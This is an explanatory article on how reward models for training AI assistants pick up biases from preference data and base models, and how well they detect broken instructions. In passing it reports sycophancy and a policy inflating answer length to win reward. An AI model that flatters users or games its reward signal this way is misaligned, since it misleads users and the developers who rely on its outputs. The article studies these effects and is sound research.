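The policy trained with the English model wrote answers more than three times as long as before, although the chosen answers in that reward model's data were only 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning can amplify a bias this way because the policy keeps generating new answers, which can be much longer than those in the original pairs. For example, when a user asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, a text format for music, the original policy gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English model, it began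 with a guide to the notation, then gave the tune, justified its choices, listed playback software and added tips on composing.

NVIDIA partly defends answers that include sections some readers don't need, because skipping a section is easier than asking for a missing one, and beginners may need the extra guidance. It also suggests that many of its general annotators, who weren't required to have special expertise, may have preferred answers written for beginners.

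The policy trained with the older Nemotron model gained 18 points on Arena-Hard with answers only 18% longer, so length alone can't explain the scores. Its use of bold text more than doubled, though, so presentation may have helped. If the judge model, like the reward model, gives higher scores to thorough, well-formatted answers, the policy's score can rise even when its answers are no more accurate.

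RM-Bench measures only whether a scorer can still detect an error when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. A scorer can do this well but give a policy little extra reward for improving its explanations or organisation.

The training runs also differed in ways that could have lowered the multilingual result. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The run with the English reward model lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual one, and used a lower learning rate. NVIDIA chose the settings that worked best for each run, but these differences prevent a clean comparison of the two reward models.

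### Which features people reward

Researchers can also look for biases directly in preference data. In an influential early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features.

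Its predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness was rewarded too. In an otherwise even comparison, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

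Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead extracted features automatically from seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and train a small network to express the difference between them as a few active features out of 32.
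2. Have a language model examine pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words. Drop the description if it doesn't match how the feature behaves on other pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

On average, these features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting helped a response win in every dataset, but most other preferences varied between datasets. Jokes helped on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people around the world, many about contentious subjects.

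*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports a similar contrast, found with a different method. The features that raised a response's score most included educational content and clear sections in HH-RLHF, and surprise and a playful tone in the Reddit dataset SHP.

Some of these preferences could mislead a reward model on other prompts. In Community Alignment, a dataset about differences in values, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those requests. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability on prompts where they are relevant. Averages can also hide disagreement. Annotators in the same dataset strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but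 an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Changing a thousand labels

All these findings are correlations, but Movva and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the labels. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning response was often unsafe. They trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the original LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four. It was right on safety 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test.

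This is stronger evidence about data than NVIDIA's comparison, because the prompts, responses and base model all stayed the same. But it doesn't show that the new reward model can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. In RewardBench 2's safety items, the correct response declines at least part of the request and the three wrong ones comply, so a model that favoured every refusal would also score higher on them. RM-Bench's requests that sound alarming but are harmless would help test for this.

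A reward model can also learn to rely on accidents of how its training data was collected. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trains 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM and another 25 on different subsets of Community Alignment, all from the small base model Llama-3.2-1B. Within each dataset, every pair is in the training data for 20 models and absent for the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models assign to the person's actual choice, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3.

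The opening answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognise and favour the style of the more popular ones. They often misranked pairs in which a usually popular model's answer lost, unless those pairs were in their training data. Reward models can't rely on such style differences in Community Alignment, because a single language model wrote all four answers to each prompt. On that dataset, they did worst on unseen pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of these users had joined in a separate recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result.

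### Two data mixtures on several base models

NVIDIA's experiments used one base model, so they can't show whether a dataset has the same effect on other base models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two mixtures of preference data, separately and together. One mixture is Skywork-Preference. The other comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, and has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The table gives the best result for each base model and choice of training data on four parts of RewardBench 2. "Focus" measures whether a reward model can tell an answer to the user's question from answers to slightly different questions.

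| Base model | Training data | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned | Tulu | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 | 62.3 |
| | Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 60.7 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 63.9 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 66.7 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 64.5 |
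| | Skywork | 60.6 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 71.6 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

Training data affected factuality scores more than the base model did. Replacing Skywork data with Tulu data raised the score by 9 to 13 points on each base model, while changing only the base model moved it by about six points at most. Some of Tulu's advantage may come from how Malik and colleagues built the test, because GPT-4o both labelled the Tulu data and helped decide which factuality answers were correct. A reward model trained on those labels could score higher by repeating GPT-4o's mistakes.

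Training on Skywork data gave better results on focus and safety for all three base models. Its sources include WildGuard, a dataset about harmful requests, which may explain some of the safety gain. However, changing the base model affected safety scores slightly more than switching between the two data mixtures.

In mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that the base model mattered most. Reward models built on Qwen, which is strong at mathematics, outscored even those ten times their size built on Llama and Tulu. But the size of Qwen's advantage depended on the training data. It led the fine-tuned Tulu model by 11 points with Skywork data and by only two with Tulu data.

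### Does the base model matter more?

Some evidence suggests that developers should focus more on the base model and less on preference data. When Malik and colleagues trained on the combined data, a reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and one that started from the Instruct version averaged 72.8. NVIDIA's older HelpSteer2 reward model, built on Llama 3.1, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, and one built on Llama 3.3 and trained on HelpSteer2 preferences scored 77.3%. The training recipe may also have changed between the two NVIDIA models.

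Widely used reward models also show values inherited from their base models. Christian and colleagues ran their one-word tests on ten leading public reward models. Across prompts about the greatest thing ever, the ten words that Gemma-based models scored highest included an average of five about relationships, such as "love" and "compassion", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't giving certain words higher scores regardless of the prompt.

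Christian and colleagues traced these differences to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Switching between two preference datasets with no pairs in common barely changed the gap between the reward models, though more data narrowed it. Two reward models from another team still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write and may preserve its values too. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, so the effect may not be limited to single words.

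Malik and colleagues found another inherited bias. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked its own base model's answers somewhat higher than the other families did. The bias remained among reward models trained on the same data.

These results don't establish that the base model matters more in general, because the answer depends on which datasets and base models a researcher compares. Malik and colleagues compared two carefully assembled mixtures, which limits how much the data could matter. They also trained some reward models on Tulu data with the preferences reversed, and one of these scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with up to 63.5 for the same base model trained on properly labelled Tulu data. NVIDIA's single base model scored between 73.5% and 82.4% on RM-Bench depending on the dataset, a larger difference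 than the apparent gain from the newer Llama.

Training settings also affect scores, which makes it harder to compare datasets. With one base model and the Tulu data, Malik and colleagues got average scores from 49.8 to 63.5 by changing only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Their table shows the best run for each combination of base model and data, so small differences may reflect luck or tuning. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the base model and response pairs fixed and changed the loss or how confident each label was. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point in their main comparisons, but the models differed in how their scores changed when the researchers edited a response's length, sentiment, agreement with the user or formatting.

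The separation between data and base model is also partly artificial, because a base model such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was itself trained on Meta's pretraining text and preference data. Experiments that hold the base model fixed show what a developer can change by choosing new comparisons, but Meta's earlier choices still affect every reward model trained from it.

Reinforcement learning shows more directly how much each choice can reduce a policy's gains. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests before this training. Competent reward models that shared the policy's base model family and had trained on similar prompts raised its average to about 60. With two that shared the family but had trained only on Skywork data, the policy reached 57.0 and 58.5. With three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reached only 54.5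 to 56.4, although those three had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among finished answers in best-of-N.

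## How well helpfulness reward models notice broken instructions

A general helpfulness label doesn't record whether a response lost because it broke a word limit or because it was dull. A reward model trained on such labels may still learn to penalise broken instructions, and two public tests measure how well it does. The Precise IF part of RewardBench 2 adds one constraint to an ordinary request. IF-RewardBench, which appeared in March 2026, uses longer instructions with about five constraints each.

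### One added constraint

Malik and colleagues built Precise IF from 160 requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They added one constraint to each, drawn from the types in Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, and checked that it made sense for the request. Strong language models wrote the responses, and verifier functions checked whether each one met the constraint. Each item has one response that does and three that don't. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the compliant response highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

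In one item, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but three leave some sentences without an emoji.

The same language model wrote all four responses to a given prompt, which limits differences in general quality. Malik and colleagues also dropped the constraints that most damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They then checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the correct response worse in some other way.

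The table compares scores on Precise IF with scores on two other parts of RewardBench 2, all in per cent.

| Scorer | Precise IF | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 54.4 | 73.3 | 92.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 79.9 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (first series) | 42.5 | 69.9 | 96.2 |
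| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.4 |

Precise IF was the weakest of the six parts for every leading scorer that Malik and colleagues list. They did much better on focus, even though a focus error is also a failure to do what the user asked. In one focus item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the environmental damage instead. That error changes the whole text, whereas leaving out a requested emoji changes almost none of the words. Reward models seem good at detecting off-topic responses and much worse at detecting responses that address the question but break an instruction about how to answer it.

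Precise IF has only 160 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about seven points. The four-point gap between the best Skywork model and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be due to chance, but the 24-point gap between that Skywork model and INF-ORM is too large to be.

A bigger base model didn't improve Precise IF scores in Malik and colleagues' training runs. With the same combined preference data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 44.4% on Precise IF and one built on the 70B version scored 41.9%, although the larger model scored seven points higher on factuality. The two Tulu sizes showed the same pattern.

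More and better preference data may help reward models notice broken instructions. The first-series Skywork model and its successor both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The training data grew from 80,000 pairs to 26 million, and the Precise IF score rose from 42.5% to 66.3%. Neither dataset labels each constraint separately, so a reward model can evidently learn something about constraints from overall preferences. The base model also matters, since the second-series model built on Qwen3-8B reached only 50%.

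### Ranking responses to longer instructions

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions: 393 single messages, 202 multi-turn conversations, and 247 with a system prompt. Sixteen language models wrote the responses, with a single model writing all eight for each instruction. The researchers kept the 6,011 responses that appear in at least one usable comparison.

Two annotators judged each response against each constraint separately, and an inspector resolved their disagreements. For instructions taken from three older benchmarks, the benchmarks' own scripts did the judging instead. Applying the Pareto rule described earlier to these labels produced 9,145 pairs with a known winner, about 11 per instruction. The winner is the longer response in 49% of pairs, so a scorer gains nothing by favouring length.

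Wen and colleagues set two tasks. In overall ranking, a scorer receives the instruction and the responses and must infer what the instruction requires. In constraint assessment, an LLM judge also receives the checklist and decides whether each response meets each item, and the responses are ranked by the share of items they meet. The researchers tested dedicated reward models only on overall ranking. The reward models' results can't be compared with the judges' results on constraint assessment, because the judges were given requirements that the reward models had to infer.

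Both tasks use Kendall's tau to compare the scorer's ranking with the correct one. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A scorer that orders seven of ten pairs correctly gets (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, and one that guesses gets about 0. These are the results for overall ranking:

| Scorer, overall ranking | Average | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
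|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 |

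The Skywork model did best among the eight dedicated reward models. Its average of 0.133 means it ordered roughly 57% of pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for Gemini-3-Flash.

The Skywork model's result with system prompts is near zero because of 50 of those 247 instructions. They come from a benchmark in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request, as in the Algiers example, and the system prompt takes precedence. The model's tau on these 50 was −0.489, so it chose the response that obeyed the user about three times in four. If every instruction counts equally, its tau on the other 197 is about 0.17, close to its single-turn result.

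Most LLM judges made the same choice. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 on these conflicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini reached only 0.161 and 0.211. These scorers may read the formatting rules correctly but apply the wrong party's rules, which is worse than guessing for a company that controls its product through a system prompt.

### Judging with a checklist

Constraint assessment produced higher figures, and Wen and colleagues also had a fresh group of people do it.

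| Judge, constraint assessment | Average | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.761 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.619 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.550 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 |

The human figure of 0.755 is well below 1, so some of these decisions are hard or open to interpretation. That figure is a more realistic target for a judge than a perfect ranking.

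Comparing the same judge's results on both tasks gives a fair measure of what the checklist adds. Gemini-3-Flash gained only 0.06 on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.11, and its result with system prompts nearly doubled, from 0.208 to 0.415. This is probably because the checklist includes only the constraints that apply, so the judge no longer has to decide whether the system prompt or the user takes precedence.

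Even with a checklist, judges are too lenient. Wen and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for constraints that responses met and those they broke. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.909 on met constraints and 0.681 on broken ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.801 and 0.151, so it missed most violations. The responses met about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge can look accurate by passing nearly everything.

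Judges were best at checking numbers and formats, and worst at checking style and whether a response stayed in a role or situation. They also struggled when an instruction set out a sequence of tasks or made one requirement depend on another. Responses from stronger language models were harder to judge, probably because they contained fewer and subtler mistakes.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if a response met a single requirement. It used 3,486 cases on which four LLM judges had at first disagreed. The hard subset is the 1,452 cases on which the four still disagreed after a closer look, and two reasoning models settled the labels for these. The scores below average a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on broken ones, so guessing gives 50%.

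| Judge | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

o3's lead means little, because it was one of the two models that settled the labels. People agreed with only 85% of the labels in a sample, so small differences near the top aren't reliable either. But the low figure for GPT-4o matters, because many researchers have used it to score instruction following. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same model's responses on another benchmark with a whole checklist at once and no written reasoning. By GPT-4o's count, the responses met 80% of their constraints. By GPT-5.1's count, they met 55%.

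Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when asked about one requirement at a time. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 70.4% with a whole checklist to 82.2% with separate questions. Wen and colleagues gave their judges the whole checklist at once, so their figures may understate what the same judges could do. They chose that method because earlier work had found it cheaper and better for reasoning models, whereas Pan and colleagues compared the methods only on two non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

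### One Skywork model, two impressions

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest Precise IF score in the table, 66.3%, but does little better than guessing in IF-RewardBench's overall ranking, with a tau of 0.133. Part of the contrast comes from the different scales, since guessing would score 25% on Precise IF, a best-of-four test, and a tau of 0 on IF-RewardBench.

The two results can be compared by converting both to accuracy on pairs. When the model picks the right response out of four, it has correctly ordered all three pairs of a right and a wrong response. When it picks a wrong one, it has correctly ordered at most two. Its accuracy on Precise IF pairs must therefore be between 66% and 89%, compared with about 57% on IF-RewardBench. The model did worse on IF-RewardBench, but the different scales make the gap look larger than it is.

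The number of constraints probably explains much of the rest. In Precise IF, every wrong response fails the one requirement that the researchers added. An IF-RewardBench instruction has 5.4 constraints on average, and two responses may both meet three of them, both break a fourth and differ only on the fifth. The reward model then has to find that difference and give it more weight than any accidental difference in wording.

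Precise IF uses only constraints simple enough for a program to check, while IF-RewardBench also covers tone, persona, and rules that apply only under certain conditions. The Skywork model's tau was only 0.153 even on single messages, so system prompts and long conversations aren't the main problem.

A third test supports this reading. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it. Wen and colleagues found that the Skywork model scored 88.1% there and Gemini-3-Flash scored 88.7%. The Skywork model also does very well on the focus items that Malik and colleagues modelled on LLMBar. It is weak when both responses attempt the right task and differ in a detail.

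### Are LLM judges better at this?

The best LLM judges score far higher than dedicated reward models on IF-RewardBench, but some of that gap is due to size. In overall ranking, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model beat two general models of similar size used as judges, Qwen-3-8B (tau of 0.097) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.000). It also narrowly beat Qwen-3-32B (0.129) and clearly beat Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (0.054). A developer who replaces a small reward model with a mid-sized general model could therefore pay more for a worse ranking.

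To rank eight responses, the judges in this experiment compared every possible pair, which takes 28 comparisons, often with written reasoning. A conventional reward model uses much less compute because it needs only eight quick scoring runs.

Wen and colleagues' prompt also gave the judges an advantage by telling them to put instruction following first. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learns its priorities from its training pairs and can't be given new ones in a prompt. Later work suggests that such guidance can matter a lot. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used as a judge, got 45.0% on Precise IF with an ordinary prompt and 76.1% with a page of written guidance on how to evaluate such responses.

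The judge gained 31 points without any change to its weights, so at least part of the original failure came from its priorities rather than its ability. The new score isn't comparable with those in the Precise IF table, however, because a language model wrote the guidance after seeing 100 of the 160 prompts with their correct answers, which left only 60 for the test. The guidance may also help with little besides this kind of item. In the same paper, guidance developed on RewardBench 2's focus items lowered a judge's factuality score by about a fifth compared with no guidance.

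In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as a judge and gave it a folder of evaluation procedures, checklists and small checking programs to open as needed. They tested it on IF-RewardBench's overall ranking with and without the folder.

| Scorer, overall ranking | Average | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 0.411 | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.287 |
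| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 0.524 | 0.619 | 0.540 | 0.413 |

Even without the folder, this fairly small model scored well ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open-weight judge in the original overall ranking. With the folder, it matched Gemini-3-Flash on average but still trailed it on system prompts. The Gemini and GPT models in Wen and colleagues' comparison are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better.

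Qwen3.5-27B's tau on IF-RewardBench is three times as high as the Skywork reward model's, a gap that general benchmarks would not have revealed. Chen and colleagues list an average over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench of 83.9 for Qwen3.5-27B alone and 85.6 for the Skywork model.

### Were these models ever meant to do this?

Both tests arguably measure something helpfulness models were never built for. In ordinary preference data, two responses can differ in accuracy, depth and clarity, and a missing emoji hardly matters next to those. Precise IF and IF-RewardBench remove such differences as far as possible and leave only compliance. Malik and colleagues explain that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. Wen and colleagues' filter, described earlier, also removed such conflicts.

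The objection is right that neither test shows how a scorer weighs compliance against quality, so a high score doesn't guarantee good judgement. Verifier functions would get 100% on Precise IF, because the same functions determined the correct answers. Yet Goldstein and colleagues warn that training on such checks can push a model away from the task itself.

A low score is harder to excuse, because a scorer that gives instruction following any weight should prefer the response that complies when two are otherwise equal. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines put instruction following ahead of factual accuracy within the correctness criterion, and UltraFeedback made it one of four rated qualities. An annotator who applied either standard to the emoji question would choose the response with all its emojis. Wen and colleagues didn't test NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 models, so it is unknown whether those guidelines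 produce a better result than 0.133.

In practice, too, reward models normally compare responses of nearly equal quality. In best-of-N and reinforcement learning, as in these tests, all the candidate responses to a prompt come from one policy model. If incidental differences in phrasing affect a reward model's scores more than a broken constraint does, it will often select a response that breaks the constraint.

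Wen and colleagues checked this on 300 new instructions from a chat service. They had fifteen scorers each pick the best of eight responses, then used annotators' labels to calculate the share of constraints that the chosen response met.

| Scorer, overall judgement | Tau on IF-RewardBench | Constraints met by the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 85.4% |
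| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.000 | 79.6% |

The judge in the last row ranked responses on IF-RewardBench no better than chance, so that row roughly shows what random choice would achieve. Compared with it, the Skywork model added about two percentage points and Gemini-3-Flash about six. These gains are modest, partly because most of the candidates already met most of their constraints.

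IF-RewardBench predicted well which scorers would choose more compliant responses. In 96 of the 105 pairs among the fifteen scorers, the scorer with the higher tau also chose more compliant responses. The Precise IF scores that Wen and colleagues measured for the same scorers ordered 84 pairs correctly. This supports using IF-RewardBench to choose a scorer for compliance. The best-of-8 experiment counted only constraints met, so it doesn't show that users preferred the selected responses.

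A reward model's average score over many skills predicts compliance with explicit constraints less reliably than it predicts general performance. When Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models, the overall RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven tasks. The correlation was lower for IFEval, the only one of the seven that tests explicit constraints.

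## Why a scorer's stated focus can miss a developer's criteria

A developer who picks a reward model because its description mentions helpfulness expects it to reward the answers that the developer wants. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The description, as the developer understands it, matches the guidelines behind the labels.
2. The labels follow those guidelines.
3. The learned score follows the labels.
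4. The score still holds on the developer's own prompts and policy model.

If any of these is false, the expectation may be wrong. A developer who is 90% sure of each one, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### What model cards leave open

Most open reward models come with a model card, a page describing the model and its training data. According to the card for *Starling-RM-34B*, a more helpful and less harmful response gets a higher score. But the model was trained on Nectar, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences, and according to the same card, it probably shares GPT-4's bias towards longer responses and certain formats. A developer who reads only the description of the scoring might expect a short, useful answer to score higher than a long, well-formatted one.

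An older scorer, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, has a card headed *Reward model trained from human feedback*, and its stated purpose is to predict which answer a human would judge better. Its listed datasets include comparisons of summaries and a set of synthetic prompts and responses, so it learned partly from human judgments on a different task, summarization, and partly from text that people may never have judged.

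NVIDIA's description of *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* fits the model's training data better. NVIDIA says the model predicts the quality of responses. It trained the model on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset from Wang and colleagues.

NVIDIA compared this model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly and who, according to NVIDIA, decided the correct order.

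| Set of pairs | Who decided | Nemotron 70B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar, neighbour | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The models are within 2.2 points of each other on the sets where people judged the responses, but Skywork's leads by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 judged them. NVIDIA suggests that Skywork's model learned GPT-4's preferences from GPT-4 labels in its training data. That is plausible, but NVIDIA was comparing a rival's model with its own, and the sets also differ in how their wrong responses were written.

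Skywork describes its updated model as excelling at "handling preferences in complex scenarios". To choose the training pairs, the company ranked synthetic examples by their scores from another reward model, ArmoRM. From a safety dataset, it kept only the pairs that an earlier reward model ordered correctly. Because the data came from several sources and passed through different filters, a developer has no single set of guidelines to compare with the description.

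### Labels without a clear reason

Even good guidelines don't always determine which of two responses is better. While preparing the data for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found many pairs with no clear reason to prefer either response. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification, differing only in phrasing. Each pair still had one response marked as chosen, so a reward model trained on such a pair would learn to prefer a phrasing that no guideline mentioned.

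Liu and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with labels produced in three ways.

| Source of the label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so on subjective pairs the language models alone got only about a quarter of the way from guessing to full agreement. A developer who cares about tone or tact depends on the labels for subjective pairs, but about three quarters of the pairs in Skywork's data are objective.

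### Labels that one score can't match

Suppose labellers prefer response A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is friendlier, and C to A because C is shorter. A reward model gives each response a single score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, which contradicts the third label. If these were the only three pairs in the training data, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest when all three scores were equal, so the model would learn none of the three preferences.

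Liu and colleagues write that such cycles typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. They kept the Bradley–Terry model because it is simple and makes results easier to compare, and relied on filtering to remove many of the conflicts.

Consistent labels don't fully determine the score either. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good scorer puts every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin wider than the spread among the correct answers. A policy model trained with a scorer that strongly favours "red" over "green" could learn to answer "red" every time.

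Seven Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on the same 26 million pairs scored between 34.0 and 81.2 on this test. Larger models generally did better, but the two 8-billion-parameter models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, differed by about eight points. NVIDIA's experiments with HelpSteer3 showed that accidental patterns in the labels, such as chosen answers being longer, can also make scores depend less on the annotators' reasons for their choices.

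### How a single number hides a trade-off

A reward model can match its description, guidelines and labels and still give a developer's most important requirement too little weight. Take an invented scorer that adds 2.0 for each point of substance, such as a useful fact or a sound piece of advice, and 0.5 if the response meets the prompt's one constraint:

score = 2.0 × points of substance + 0.5 if the constraint is met

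| Response | Points of substance | Constraint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Met | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | Broken | 6.0 |
| C | 1 | Met | 2.5 |

Response B gains 2.0 over A for its extra point of substance and loses 0.5 for breaking the constraint, so it scores 1.5 higher. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a probability of 0.82 that a labeller would prefer B. This may accurately predict what most people would choose, but a developer for whom the constraint is mandatory needs A ranked first and B last.

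In best-of-N, a user would see B every time. Reinforcement learning with a weak drift penalty (β = 0.1) could make B about 3.3 million times as likely as A, even if the two started out equally likely.

The developer also can't tell from the score whether a response met the constraint, because one that met it and had 2.75 points of substance would get the same 6.0 as B. Raising the constraint's weight above 2.0 would put A ahead of B, but a response that broke the constraint and had two more points of substance than B would still beat A until the weight passed 4.0. Unless the substance score is capped, no fixed weight makes the constraint mandatory.

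NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates several attributes separately, including complexity and verbosity, so a developer can weight those ratings differently. But none of the attributes covers a company's own rule, such as never naming a competitor.

### From benchmark scores to better answers

A reward model's accuracy on a public test may not carry over to a developer's system. But in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment, RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Factuality scores best predicted the average result, while mathematics scores were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

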